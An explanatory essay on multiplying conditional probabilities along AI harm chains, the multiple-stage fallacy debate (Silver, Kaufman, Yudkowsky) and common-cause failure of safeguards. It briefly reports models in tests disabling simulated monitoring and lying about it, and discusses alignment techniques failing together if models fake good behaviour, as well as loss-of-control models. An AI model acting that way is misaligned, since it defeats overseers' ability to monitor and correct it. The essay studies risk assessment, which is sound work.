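# Long causal chains and the multiple-stage fallacy in presenting AI risk

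## Chains from a laboratory finding to harm, and how their probability is calculated

A harm chain is a sequence of events, or steps, leading from a starting point, such as a laboratory finding about an AI system, to some harm in the world. People who assess AI risk use harm chains to explain why a finding matters, and sometimes to estimate the probability of the harm by giving each step a probability and multiplying these together. This method is ordinary probability theory, and engineers have used it for decades. However, a longer list of steps tends to give a smaller answer, and critics call the misleading use of this tendency the multiple-stage fallacy.

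The problem typically comes up when researchers show a government official that an AI model misbehaved in a test, and the official asks how likely that is to hurt anyone. The model might, for example, have disabled a simulated monitoring system and then produced false statements about having done so. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the field from February 2026, reports that models have done this in laboratory settings.

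The researchers cannot look up the probability that a laboratory finding will lead to harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists three factors that would allow an AI system to escape human control: the system has the necessary capabilities, it has a propensity to use them harmfully, and people deploy it where it has the access and opportunity to cause harm. But the report describes the likelihood of this outcome as uncertain, and includes a lack of detailed threat modelling among the gaps in the evidence. A later paper, *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), criticises existing studies for mostly measuring isolated failures and leaving unclear how to combine them. Its own method multiplies three factor scores, which gives an index rather than a probability. The October 2026 review *Assessing the Empirical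 Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* rates the plausibility of loss of control as weak on current test evidence, but attributes that rating to the immaturity of the tests and warns against taking it to mean that the risk is low.

So the researchers have to construct an answer, and the obvious way is to ask what else would have to happen before anyone got hurt. The following chain of events is hypothetical and will serve as the running example.

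1. The behaviour also occurs outside tests.
2. Someone deploys a system prone to it where it could do damage.
3. The system misbehaves there.
4. Nobody stops it in time.
5. The damage is severe.

The laboratory finding itself is not on the list. It has already happened, so every probability below takes it as given.

### Conditional and joint probability

What the official wants, if this chain is the right one, is the joint probability of the five steps: the probability that all of them happen. To get there the researchers need a second notion, conditional probability, which is the probability of an event given that certain others have happened. Mathematicians write the probability of B given A as P(B|A) and define it as

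P(B|A) = P(A and B) / P(A).

The conditional probability of B given A is the share of cases with A that also have B. Orloff and Bloom illustrate this with three tosses of a fair coin in *Conditional Probability, Independence and Bayes' Theorem*, a set of lecture notes from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Only one of the eight equally likely sequences is all heads, so the probability of three heads is 1/8. If someone reveals that the first toss came up heads, four sequences remain and one of them is all heads, so the probability rises to 1/4. The probability changes because the observer has learned more about the tosses, even though the coin is the same.

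People easily confuse P(B|A) with P(A|B). Orloff and Bloom give the example of a disease that 0.5% of people have and a test that misses 10% of sick people and wrongly flags 5% of healthy people. Among 10,000 people, 50 are sick and 45 of those test positive, but so do about 498 of the 9,950 healthy people. Someone who tests positive therefore has the disease with probability 45/543, or about 8.3%, even though a sick person tests positive 90% of the time.

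The same confusion can arise in the official's meeting. An official who is told that a dangerous model would nearly always fail a certain test learns the probability of failure given danger. The official needs the probability of danger given failure, which also depends on how common dangerous models are and how often harmless ones fail. The harm chain has the same asymmetry. If severe damage comes about through the five listed steps, the behaviour must have occurred outside tests, but when the behaviour does occur outside tests, the other four steps must still occur for the severe damage to come about.

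### The chain rule

Rearranging the definition of conditional probability gives a formula for two events:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B|A).

For a third event, treat "A and B" as a single event and apply the same formula again. The result is the chain rule:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B|A) × P(C|A and B).

The same method works for any number of events, with each event's probability conditioned on all the earlier ones. Tsun illustrates this in *Independence*, a chapter of a university textbook, with the probability that the top three cards of a shuffled 52-card pack are the ace of spades, the ten of clubs and the four of diamonds, in that order. The first factor is 1/52, the second is 1/51 because 51 cards remain, and the third is 1/50. The product is 1 in 132,600.

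The chain rule is always valid. It follows from the definition of conditional probability and assumes nothing about whether the events influence each other. If a step has probability zero, some of the conditional probabilities may be undefined, but the whole chain then has probability zero anyway. Any sensible dispute about a probability calculated for a harm chain must therefore be about the inputs or about which event the result is the probability of.

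The order in which one considers the events doesn't change the result, because "A and B" is the same event as "B and A". Tsun points out that one can break up the probability of *n* events in any of *n*! orders, or 120 for five steps. Researchers normally use chronological order because it is easier to imagine a situation as it unfolds than to work back from the end.

Under the chain rule, the researchers in the running example must estimate five specific probabilities. For step 1, they estimate the probability that the behaviour occurs outside tests. For step 2, they assume that it does and estimate how likely someone is to deploy a system prone to it where it could do damage. By step 4, they assume that the behaviour occurs outside tests, that a prone system is deployed somewhere sensitive, and that it is currently misbehaving, and they estimate how likely it is that nobody stops it in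 time. The chain rule does not use the probability that people fail to stop misbehaving AI systems in general, or as the world looks today.

Drawing the chain as a tree can help. Each fork shows what might happen next, and each branch carries a conditional probability. As Orloff and Bloom explain, the probability of reaching any point is the product of the probabilities along the path to it. Engineers do much the same in probabilistic risk assessment. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of nuclear safety, where analysts trace and quantify the sequences of events that could damage a reactor's core. Traditional assessments can typically draw on records of past failures, but no such records exist for most steps in an AI harm chain, so their probabilities are judgements.

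### Independence, "and" and "or"

There is a shortcut that looks like the chain rule and is much less safe. Two events are independent if learning that one happened leaves the probability of the other unchanged, so that P(B|A) = P(B). In that case, and only then, one can ignore the conditions and multiply the plain probabilities:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B).

Successive tosses of a coin are the standard example of independent events, though Orloff and Bloom add that in real experiments one always has to check that the events are independent. If the coin lands in honey and nobody cleans it, the first toss may affect the second.

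Cards dealt from one pack are not independent. The second card has a 1/4 chance of being a spade if the first card is unknown, but a 12/51 chance if the first was a spade, because one spade is gone. The chance that both are spades is therefore 1/4 × 12/51, or about 5.9%. Multiplying 1/4 by 1/4 would give 6.25%. The error is small here, but it can be larger in other cases, and the estimate can be too high or too low.

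Three or more events are independent only if the product formula holds for every combination of two or more of them, which for five steps means 26 equations. Tsun remarks that students seldom have to prove independence because the problem usually tells them to assume it, but researchers briefing an official need a reason to assume it.

The harm chains calculated so far are conjunctive, which means they require every listed condition to hold. Other risks are disjunctive and require only one of the listed conditions to hold. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, a reference entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives a bound for each. A conjunction can be no more probable than its least probable condition, and a disjunction is at least as probable as its most probable one. The entry's example of a conjunctive model is the argument in Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*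 (2021), which has six premises, each conditional on the ones before it.

A disaster that needs all of several conditions can be far less likely than one that needs only one of them. If there are five independent conditions, each with a probability of 50%, a disaster that needs all five has a probability of 1/32, or about 3.1%. A disaster that needs only one has a probability of 1 − 1/32, or about 96.9%, because it is avoided only if none of the five conditions holds.

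Real cases tend to combine steps that must all succeed with alternative paths to the same outcome. Tsun gives the example of a small communications network in which a message can take either of two paths, each made of two links that must both work. If each link works half the time, independently of the others, each path works 25% of the time. The message gets through about 44% of the time, because it needs only one path.

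### Five steps, then ten

Now the researchers fill in their five numbers. Suppose they have no strong view about any of the steps, and after some thought they settle on 50% for each, given the steps before it. The calculation is then the same as for five heads in a row:

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.03125, or about 3.1%.

The official may find this reassuring. None of the researchers believes any particular step is unlikely, yet the calculated probability of the whole chain is about one in thirty-two.

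A chain of plausible steps can be improbable overall, even when the steps are not all assigned 50%. The online essay *ai doom is not only disjunctive* describes four steps by which the first project to build artificial general intelligence (AI with roughly the range of human abilities) could lead to catastrophe. It assigns 35% to the first step and 25%, 75% and 80% to the next three, each conditional on the earlier steps. The essay notes that no single step looks implausible, but multiplying the probabilities gives 5.25% for the whole chain.

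New evidence about one step can change the result a good deal. If the researchers come back to the official having established that the behaviour does occur outside tests, the first factor rises from 50% to 100%. If the other four stay put, the chain doubles, from 3.1% to 6.25%. (They might not stay put, since what the researchers learned about the first step may also bear on the later ones.)

The result can also change without any new evidence. Suppose a colleague finds the list too coarse and divides step 2 into two events: a company adopts a system prone to the behaviour, and it gives that system access to something it could damage. Step 4 can also be divided, since automatic monitoring has to miss the problem and then the staff have to miss it as well. With a little ingenuity, the other three steps can be divided in the same way. The researchers now have ten sensible steps but still no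 strong view on any of them, so they give each a probability of 50%. The product is 0.00098, or about 0.1%.

The table gives the joint probability for a few other combinations, with every step at the same conditional probability.

| Probability of each step | 3 steps | 5 steps | 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12.5% | 3.1% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 34.3% | 16.8% | 2.8% |
| 90% | 72.9% | 59.0% | 34.9% |

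An official who saw the first version heard "one in thirty-two", and an official who saw the second heard "one in a thousand". Only the list changed between the two meetings. Nobody ran an experiment, no company changed its plans, and the model did not become any safer. The multiplication is correct in both versions, but both numbers are estimates for the same chain, so at least one of them must be wrong.

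Whether a small product deserves belief turns on three questions, and Carlsmith raises a version of each as a worry about his own argument.

The chain rule requires the probability of each step given that all the earlier steps have happened. A researcher can write "given the previous steps" at the top of the page and still estimate step 4 by picturing the world as it is now. Carlsmith worries that people may find it hard to properly imagine what they would believe if the earlier premises had turned out true.

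The product is the probability that all five listed events happen, but the official asked how likely it is that somebody gets hurt. The two probabilities are equal only if every step is necessary for the harm.

Would the researchers have reached roughly the same figure if they had divided the same path into three steps, or ten, and thought as carefully about each one?

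## The multiple-stage fallacy: what the charge says

The phrase "multiple-stage fallacy" comes from a March 2016 Facebook post by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In the post, Yudkowsky criticises a forecast about an American election. Like the researchers' five-step chain, the forecast lists events that must all happen, assigns each a 50% probability, and ends with a small overall probability.

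### Six hurdles for Donald Trump

In August 2015 Nate Silver, the founder of the forecasting website FiveThirtyEight, published an article called "Trump's Six Stages of Doom". In it he listed six stages Donald Trump would have to get through to win the Republican nomination for president. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, an entry in an online reference work, names them as "Free-for-all", "Heightened scrutiny", "Iowa and New Hampshire" (the first two states to vote), "Winnowing", "Delegate accumulation" and "Endgame". Silver thought Trump had at best a 50% chance at each stage. Six 50% chances multiply to 1/64, or about 1.6%, and Silver put Trump's chance of the nomination at 2%.

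Trump won the nomination. When Yudkowsky wrote his post, Trump had already passed the first four stages, and prediction markets (where people bet on events, so that prices work as probabilities) gave him a 74% chance of winning it. On Silver's figures, a candidate with two stages left would have had a 25% chance (0.5 × 0.5).

Yudkowsky allowed that giving Trump a low probability in August 2015 "might not have been crazy", since Trump's success surprised many people. But he objected to the 25% chance that Silver's numbers implied Trump would have of passing the last two stages if he passed the first four. That figure assumed that Trump would have no better than a 50% chance at each remaining stage, even after beating the odds four times in a row.

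Yudkowsky previously called this kind of argument the "Conjunction Fallacy Fallacy". The conjunction fallacy is the mistake of judging a combination of events more probable than one of those events alone, and people who know about it learn to distrust detailed stories. He complained that anyone can exploit this good habit to make any event look very improbable, by breaking it into stages and reminding the audience to avoid the conjunction fallacy. He changed the name after a reader pointed out that it was a problem.

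### How the number comes out too low

Yudkowsky describes three errors. The first is multiplying probabilities without conditioning each on the earlier stages. When Silver considered whether Trump would collect enough delegates between March and June, he should have imagined a world in which Trump had already won in Iowa and New Hampshire and outlasted most of his rivals. Yudkowsky suspects that Silver instead pictured the Trump of August 2015, whom he expected to fade.

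Silver certainly knew the chain rule, as Arbital remarks, but Yudkowsky thinks that knowing it only partly protects against the fallacy. A forecaster who just supposes that Trump wins the first four stages "for some reason" tends to leave the rest of their picture of American politics unchanged. Someone who watches it happen looks for the reason, and may conclude that Republican voters don't care about the things that were expected to defeat him. That conclusion also affects the estimates for the last two stages. The researchers in the running example face the same difficulty at step 4.

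Yudkowsky develops this point in *Hero Licensing*, a 2017 dialogue. A character named Eliezer gives himself a 10% chance of writing an extremely popular work of Harry Potter fan fiction, and a sceptic named Pat doubts he can do it. Pat asks him for the key factors and assigns each a probability: 80% that he stays enthusiastic, 50% that he writes fast enough, 25% that he can get the story in his head onto the page, and 50% that he learns quickly enough to make up for his weaknesses. The product is 5%, before Pat has considered the audience. Eliezer objects that his writing speed depends on his enthusiasm, so Pat offers to ask again with the proper conditions. Eliezer replies that Pat would have given exactly the same numbers, because people choose low numbers that sound reasonable however the question is worded. If he is right, adding "given the previous steps" to the question corrects the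 notation without changing the estimate. Yudkowsky offers no experiment to support this.

A list can also leave out other routes to the same outcome, so that some of its steps are not necessary. Eliezer complains that in Pat's universe "nobody ever tries harder or repairs something after it goes wrong". Eliezer might win an audience, then start writing more slowly, and still produce a successful book.

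The mistake in Silver's sixth stage can count as an unnecessary step or as a bad conditional probability, depending on how the step is worded. In the 2016 post, Yudkowsky said that overlooked alternatives had not played a critical role in Silver's forecast. The Arbital entry, however, counts the sixth stage as an example of one, because Trump gathered so many delegates in the fifth that there was no convention fight. If "Endgame" means that Trump wins a fight at the convention, he didn't need it. If it means that the convention nominates him, he did need it, but its conditional probability was close to 100% once he had a majority of the delegates.

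The remaining error, Yudkowsky says, is that people tend to give middling probabilities to whatever they consider, so a long enough list will drive the probability of anything towards zero. This happens even if the person making the argument lets the audience supply the probabilities. It also gives a motivated sceptic a reason to keep adding stages. In *Hero Licensing* he claims that anyone who lists four factors, let alone ten, has in effect answered most real-world questions with "no, a priori".

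Yudkowsky thinks this error is most dangerous for people who have read about overconfidence. The market price of 74% with two stages to go implied that Trump had something like a 90% chance of accumulating enough delegates and then an 80% chance of winning the convention. (Arbital swaps the two figures, but the product is 72% either way.) Without the market price, Yudkowsky says, such figures would have sounded overconfident, and somebody would have pointed out that events people call 90% likely usually happen less than nine times out of ten.

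Avoiding very high probabilities may be good advice for a single judgement, but it distorts the final estimate when a forecaster applies it to every step of a chain. Suppose a process succeeds 72% of the time and is divided into ten equally likely steps. Each step must then have a conditional probability of about 97%. A forecaster who refuses to go above 90% on any step cannot get an answer higher than 35%, however good the evidence is.

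One commenter on Yudkowsky's post saw no particular evidence that the fallacy is common, and worried much more about people trusting flimsy, oversimplified models. Another replied that multiplying the stages into a tiny probability is itself an extreme claim, so this style of reasoning also leads to overconfidence. Both worries can apply to the same calculation, because someone who is too cautious about the probability of each step will end up too sure that the final outcome won't happen.

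### The cryonics dispute

Yudkowsky's second example, which he called "absolutely ridiculous and egregious", was a blog post by Jeff Kaufman on cryonics, the practice of freezing people after death in the hope that future technology can revive them. In Silver's case, the outcome is known, but readers largely have to guess how he reasoned about each stage. Kaufman wrote down much of his reasoning, so readers can check for each of the three errors separately.

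In *Breaking Down Cryonics Probabilities* (2011), Kaufman was deciding whether to spend about $300 a year on cryonics, and estimated that he would need odds of at least 1 in 33. He listed about thirty things that could go wrong, from botched paperwork to nobody in the future wanting to run a simulation of his brain. He gave each a probability and multiplied the chances of avoiding them. Yudkowsky said that the post used unconditional probabilities and ignored alternatives "at great length", and invited middling numbers as much as possible.

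Kaufman answered in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016). He was right that he had not used unconditional probabilities. A footnote to his original post explains that each probability assumes none of the earlier failures has happened. For example, his cryonics company would be much more likely to go bankrupt if society collapsed, so his figure for bankruptcy covers only the cases where society survives and the company fails anyway. He wondered whether Yudkowsky had missed this because it was in a footnote.

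Kaufman conceded that it is hard to update far enough on an imagined success, and called this a real drawback of the method and a reason to take its predictions less seriously. He had tried to allow for it by giving a low probability to simulating him being too expensive, because a world that had got that far would probably have very cheap computers. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post thought he had still not gone far enough. The commenter said that Kaufman's estimates implied only about a 3% chance that getting and keeping him frozen would go well. If it did go well, there should be some explanation other than luck, such as cryonics having become big and successful, and then someone would be more likely to develop the technology to read a frozen brain. The commenter doubted that anyone could make such adjustments properly for some thirty items, and that seems fair. Kaufman asked himself the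 right questions, but nobody can tell from the footnote whether he adjusted his estimates enough.

Kaufman saw one main path from signing up to waking up, which ended in a computer simulation. The obvious alternative was to thaw and repair the body itself, but he put the chance of that succeeding below 0.1% because the chemicals that protect frozen tissue are so toxic. He thought other suggestions, such as copies of him in other universes, were even less likely. A critic could dispute these judgements, but Kaufman had considered the alternatives and given a reason for leaving them out.

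The complaint about middling numbers was partly fair to Kaufman's first version, which had so many entries marked "other" that together they gave a 75% chance of failure. By the end of 2012 he had corrected this and tried the new list of 24 questions on some friends during a bus journey. *More Cryonics Probability Estimates* (2012) reports the results. Kaufman explained beforehand that each probability should assume success at all the earlier steps. For each question, the participants settled on their own answers before sharing them.

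The six people, Kaufman included, ended up with chances of success of roughly 1 in 2, 1 in 5, 1 in 9, 1 in 23, 1 in 44 and 1 in 1,500. If they had all answered 50% to every question, they would all have arrived at about 1 in 17 million. The most optimistic of them, Kelly, put the overall chance of failure at just 35%, which takes an average of about 98% per step. So a long list does not force a tiny answer on people who are willing to use high probabilities. (This was a handful of acquaintances on a bus, so it says little about how most people would respond.)

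Much of Kaufman's pessimism came from a single question, whether current freezing methods preserve everything that matters. He put the chance that they don't at 95%, after reading a neuroscientist's comments on the damage to connections between brain cells. The other five ranged from 0% to 60%. If he had been as confident as Kelly on that question and changed nothing else, his answer would have been about 1 in 75, twenty times higher, though still short of the odds he wanted. Breaking the problem down helped to find this disagreement about brain tissue.

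Kaufman doesn't seem especially timid in his individual estimates either. In a shared spreadsheet titled *Cryonics Probabilties*, he gives more than half of the steps at least a 90% chance of going right. The charge might better fit the economist Robin Hanson's breakdown in the same spreadsheet, which has ten steps, nine at 80% and one at 50%, for a total of 1 in 15. The nine identical figures look more like a default than separate judgements. According to a note at the top, the question of independence is mostly dismissed in the models other than Kaufman's.

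None of this satisfied Yudkowsky, who had already seen the revised version in 2012. In the LessWrong discussion under *More Cryonics Probability Estimates*, he called it a "bias-manipulating 'unpacking' trick". Unpacking means replacing a general description of an event with a list of the specific ways it could happen. He said he could make cryonics sound almost certain to work by lumping the failures into one or two categories and listing the paths to success in more and more detail.

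Another participant calculated the effect of each trick. If people will not assign more than 99% to any step, their estimate for a hundred necessary steps falls below 37%. If they will not assign less than 1% to any route, their estimate for a hundred independent routes rises above 63%. Someone else sensibly suggested that unpacking both the failures and the successes would at least be better than unpacking neither.

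Nobody has been revived yet, so there is no outcome to settle the matter. But the exchange is a fair test of the label. Yudkowsky presented Kaufman's post as an extreme example of the fallacy, yet one of his main accusations was wrong, another depended on alternatives he had not named, and Kaufman had already dealt with much of the third.

Several commenters on the 2016 post thought the name was partly to blame. One said it encourages equivocation between breaking an event into stages and making the particular mistakes that Yudkowsky describes. Yudkowsky did try to identify mistakes in Silver's case, but with Kaufman, the commenter felt, he seemed to treat the mere presence of multiple stages as an excuse for not making an argument. Another said that calling the method a fallacy lets a critic point to an example and imply that it must be wrong. Kaufman wanted to see more cases of people using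 the approach, and whether it had helped them, before anyone called it a fallacy.

### What one missed forecast can prove

Events with a probability of 2% happen one time in fifty, so Trump's nomination does not by itself refute Silver's 2% forecast, but it is evidence against it. Silver later suggested that his starting probability should have been 10 to 12%, a claim discussed in *Nate Silver mostly puts his finger on what happened* (Wang, 2016). Trump's nomination was six times as probable on a 12% forecast as on a 2% forecast, so it favours the higher figure by six to one. This is useful evidence about the forecast, but much weaker evidence about the method that produced it.

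Silver could have reached the better number with the same method. Raising each of his six stages from 50% to 70% gives 11.8%, which is within the range he later preferred.

The market's 74% and Silver's 25% were also based on different information. In August 2015, the right probability for the last two stages, given the first four, was an average over every way Trump might pass those four, including narrowly. Traders in March 2016 knew how he had passed them. Their price of 74% suggests that 25% was too low, but a reasonable forecaster in August could have given a figure well below 74%.

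"We made a big mistake," Silver wrote in May 2016, in a post-mortem quoted by Business Insider's *NATE SILVER: Why I 'screwed up' on Donald Trump*. He thought most of the problem may have been that his early forecasts weren't based on a statistical model. Morris (2016) explains in *The One Huuuuuge Thing Donald Trump Taught Nate Silver About Big Data* that Silver and his colleagues had turned their "subjective odds" into percentages, which made them look more precise than they were. They had little data for building a model, because the modern nomination process dates only from 1972. Silver also said he had over-learned a lesson from the previous election, when he had criticised experts for being too dismissive of another outsider, Herman Cain, who then dropped out.

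Sam Wang, a rival forecaster at the Princeton Election Consortium, agreed about the missing model but thought the data had long pointed to Trump. The Consortium's *Thoughts on Faulty Priors* blames belief in "The Party Decides", the theory that party insiders largely determine who wins the nomination. Analysts who believed the theory found it hard to accept the polls. If this is right, a forecaster with the same belief but no list of stages would probably have been wrong about Trump too.

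The way the example was found also weakens it as evidence, because people tend to re-examine a 2% forecast only when the event happens. If Trump had dropped out in the autumn of 2015, few people would have gone back to ask whether Silver had conditioned his fifth stage properly. *Rethinking probabilistic prediction in the wake of the 2016 U.S. presidential election* (2017) describes a tendency, even among statisticians, to judge an analysis by its result. *Hero Licensing* has a similar weakness, because Yudkowsky wrote it about a book he knew had succeeded.

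A proper test would take many forecasts made in stages and compare their accuracy with that of forecasts of the same events made in one go. Kaufman asked for examples of this kind and offered one of his own. Businesses often estimate what share of people will complete a process by estimating the share who get through each step, and he says this works a lot better than guessing the overall rate. In a comment on Kaufman's Facebook post about the dispute, someone who had taken part in the Good Judgement Project, a forecasting research programme, recalled that the top forecasters there used this approach all the time.

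Both examples count against a general ban, but the business example is an easy case. A company can measure what share of the thousands of customers who reach the payment page go on to pay. That share is a conditional probability, and nobody has to imagine anything to get it. The researchers trying to answer the official have no such counts for most of their steps. The forecasters' experience is closer to the researchers' situation, although it is one person's recollection, not a measured comparison.

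### Where the fault lies

Yudkowsky goes beyond the three errors and objects to the method itself. In *Hero Licensing* his characters say that breaking a claim into a conjunction of many steps with informal probabilities is not worth repairing, even with a correction for the expected bias, and Arbital quotes him calling the approach "a doomed methodology". He prefers to think hard about the problem, give one overall probability, and practise on questions whose answers are soon known. He still sees a use for listing possible failures in order to plan for them, and he is open to changing his mind about the probabilities if someone can show that a break-it-down procedure gives better judgements.

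These errors don't justify rejecting multi-stage arguments altogether. A later commenter on LessWrong jokingly defined the "multiple stage fallacy fallacy" as the mistaken idea that the chain rule is false. The commenter agreed that Yudkowsky had noticed something real, but identified it as two specific mistakes. People treat optional stages as required, and they fail to condition properly, which makes the numbers too low. The commenter thought too many people had picked up the name without looking for the actual mistake.

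Multiplying the conditional probabilities is valid for any number of steps. If the resulting probability of a harm is too low, then at least one of the conditional probabilities was too low, or the harm can happen without at least one of the steps.

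## Steps that share a cause

Forecasters often set conditional probabilities too low because they overlook a cause that the steps of a harm chain share. A commenter on LessWrong gives an extreme example. A jar holds jelly beans that are all red, all green or all blue, and nobody knows which. The first draw has a 1/3 chance of being blue. If it is, each of the other 99 draws has a 100% conditional probability of being blue, so the probability of 100 blue draws is also 1/3. Someone who overlooks the shared colour, gives every draw a 1/3 chance and multiplies will get about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁸.

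The colour of the jar is a common cause, a fact that makes several steps more likely, or less likely, together. The steps of an AI harm chain are less closely linked, but a looser link can still change their combined probability a good deal.

### The five steps in two possible worlds

Suppose the researchers in the running example don't know how seriously the AI industry takes safety. They think there is a 1/3 chance that the world is lax, in which case each of their five steps has a 90% chance of happening. Otherwise the world is careful, and each step has a 30% chance. Within either world the steps are independent. The probability of any one step, taken alone, is

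1/3 × 0.9 + 2/3 × 0.3 = 0.5.

A researcher who considers each step by itself will therefore say 50% five times, and be right five times. Multiplying those answers gives the familiar 3.1%. The true joint probability is

1/3 × 0.9⁵ + 2/3 × 0.3⁵ = 0.1968 + 0.0016, or about 19.8%.

That is more than six times higher. The chain rule gives the same 19.8% if the researchers use the correct conditional probabilities, which rise along the chain.

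| Step | Probability, given the steps before it | Probability that the world is lax, once this step has happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 60% |
| 2 | 66% | 82% |
| 3 | 79% | 93% |
| 4 | 86% | 98% |
| 5 | 89% | 99% |

The steps in this example are evidence for one another, but none causes another. Step 1 is three times as likely in a lax world as in a careful one, so when it happens, the probability of a lax world rises from 33% to 60%. The probability of step 2 is then 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.3, or 66%. Once the first four steps have happened, the researchers can be almost sure they live in the lax world, and they should expect step 5.

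Dividing the chain into more steps increases the error. With ten steps of the same kind, naive multiplication gives 0.1%, while the true figure is 11.6%, more than a hundred times higher. Evidence for one step also makes the other steps more likely, because they share a cause. If the researchers establish that the behaviour occurs outside tests, the naive figure rises to 6.25%, but the true one rises to 39.7%.

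The 90% and 30% are invented, and other numbers would give different answers. The joint probability would be 50% if all five steps always happened together or not at all, and zero if one step always prevented another. Five standalone probabilities of 50% are compatible with any joint probability in that range, so the researchers also need some view of how the steps are connected to work out the risk.

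### Shared causes in the world

Some of these connections exist regardless of anyone's estimates. A company racing a competitor may deploy a system before testing it properly, and may also have too few people watching what the system does. Careless deployment (step 2) and weak monitoring (step 4) would then both result from the race.

Engineers call this problem common-cause failure and have studied it for decades. The International Atomic Energy Agency defines it as "multiple failures of components from shared root causes". It is most dangerous where a design relies on redundancy, meaning spare components that can each do the job alone. NASA's *Multi Purpose Habitat PRA Training*, a set of slides on probabilistic risk assessment, gives the example of two valves on redundant lines. The valves are similar in design and manufacture and have the same workload and surroundings, so whatever makes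 one fail may well make the other fail too.

The simplest way to put numbers on this is the beta-factor model. The analyst starts with the probability that a component fails and assigns a fraction of it, β, to causes that disable the whole group at once. The rest covers failures that strike one component at a time. If each valve fails 1% of the time and all the failures are independent, both valves fail 1 time in 10,000. If a tenth of each valve's failures come from shared causes, the probability that both fail is

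0.001 + 0.009² ≈ 0.00108, or about 1 in 925.

As a system gains spare components, failures with a shared cause soon account for nearly all the risk. Ten independent components that each fail 1% of the time have a 10⁻²⁰ probability of all failing together. If 1% of each component's failures come from a cause shared by all ten, that probability rises to about 10⁻⁴, and adding an eleventh component of the same kind would hardly reduce it.

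The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) handbook covers this model and two more detailed ones. The multiple Greek letter model has separate parameters for the chance that a failure shared by two components also reaches a third, then a fourth, and so on. The alpha-factor model uses the fractions of failure events that involve exactly one component, exactly two, and so on.

Before using any of them, analysts have to group components by similarities such as manufacturer, maintenance and environment. The NRC warned in 2025 that uncertainties in modelling common-cause failures could lead analysts to overestimate the potential for such failures, and that this could affect decisions.

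The mathematics also applies to harm chains, because a disaster that several safeguards are meant to prevent happens only if all of them fail. The researchers can use the engineers' habit of asking what the safeguards have in common, but not the values of β, which nuclear analysts estimate from records of past failures.

In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) ask whether alignment techniques, the methods developers use to keep AI systems from causing harm, are likely to fail together. Suppose a developer could rely on one technique that fails 1% of the time, or on ten that each fail 10% of the time. If the ten fail independently, they all fail at once in only one in 10 billion cases. If they always fail together, the probability of failure is 10%, and the developer would be safer with the single technique.

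Dung and Mai examined seven techniques and seven conditions that might make them fail. They found that three techniques that fit easily into current training share almost all their weaknesses. These are training on human feedback, training on feedback from another AI, and weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model. For example, all three could fail if models learn early on to fake good behaviour, or if checking an answer is not much easier than producing one.

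A developer who stacks these three therefore gets much less protection than multiplying their failure rates would suggest. A technique with different weaknesses can add more protection, even if it is less reliable. If one layer fails 10% of the time, adding a second that fails in exactly the same cases leaves the risk at 10%, while adding an independent one that fails 30% of the time lowers it to 3%.

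Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and they based it on argument, not on measured failures. Two techniques that are both vulnerable to a deceptive model might still fail on different occasions, so a shared weakness doesn't imply that their failures are close to perfectly correlated.

One safeguard can also depend directly on another. *What are the odds?* (Grossi, 2025) examines a model with four protections against human extinction. Technical barriers could keep AI from becoming extremely powerful, humanity could ban it, its goals could turn out to be compatible with human survival (alignment), or people could detect and disable the dangerous systems (oversight). If each protection has a 50% chance of failing, given that the earlier ones have failed, the probability of disaster is 6.25%.

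Grossi points out that people will probably use AI to oversee AI. If half the ways of achieving oversight need aligned AI, a failure of alignment rules those out. The chance that oversight works then drops from 50% to 25%, and the probability of disaster rises to 9.4%. Grossi then counts a ban on powerful AI as another way of achieving oversight. Because the ban has also failed by that point, the probability of disaster rises to 10.4%.

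The increase is modest, and it depends on splitting probability equally between possibilities that nobody knows much about, a principle that Grossi admits is controversial. A defender of the model could also answer that its 50% for oversight was already conditional on alignment having failed. But someone who arrives at 50% by thinking about oversight in general has probably included methods that the earlier steps rule out.

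### When an early step makes a later one less likely

Dependence can also lower the joint probability. Suppose the system's misbehaviour at step 3 causes minor but visible damage, so the staff start watching it more closely and a regulator takes an interest. If this reduces the probability of step 4 from 50% to 20%, and the other four steps stay at 50%, the whole chain has a probability of 1.25%. Someone who ignored the dependence and answered 3.1% would be overestimating the risk.

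Nuclear power is a larger-scale precedent. Grossi cites the view that the accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima made reactors much harder to build, and that an alarming AI incident could likewise lead to a ban on the most powerful systems. But Grossi also argues that such a reaction can backfire. Research funding dried up after the nuclear accidents, and arguably the world still runs older, less safe reactors as a result. If funding for AI research dried up after an incident and someone built a very powerful system anyway, people might have only outdated methods for controlling it. The incident would then have made powerful AI less likely to be built, but harder to control if it were.

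A warning helps only if somebody notices it and has time to act. An incident this year may change the rules for systems that companies deploy next year, but it can't stop a system whose misbehaviour turns into severe damage within an hour.

The effect also has to be large to cancel out a strong common cause. In the two-worlds example, the probability of step 4 given the earlier steps would have to fall from 86% to about 14% to bring the total back to 3.1%, with the other conditional probabilities unchanged. And people in a lax world are more likely to ignore warnings.

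### One outlook behind several estimates

The common cause can also be a belief held by the person making the estimates. Someone who is too optimistic about AI in general will probably underestimate the probability of every step, even if the steps are not physically connected.

The two-worlds calculation also applies here. Suppose a researcher gives each step a 30% chance, a gloomier colleague gives each 90%, and the researcher thinks there is a 1/3 chance that the colleague is right about AI. The joint probability is again 19.8%. Each step that happens is evidence for the colleague's view, so the researcher should give that view more weight when estimating the next step.

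A 2023 LessWrong post looked for signs of a shared outlook in the probabilities that reviewers of Carlsmith's report gave its six premises. The correlation was positive for 13 of the 15 pairs of premises, so reviewers who gave one premise a high probability tended to give the others high probabilities too. If each correlation were an independent coin toss, the chance of 13 or more being positive would be 0.4%.

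The post's author says this result deserves almost no trust. The 15 correlations aren't independent, so the coin-toss comparison doesn't really apply. The author also left out one anonymous reviewer, had to split up another's combined figures, and wonders in a footnote whether they would have included the result if it had pointed the other way.

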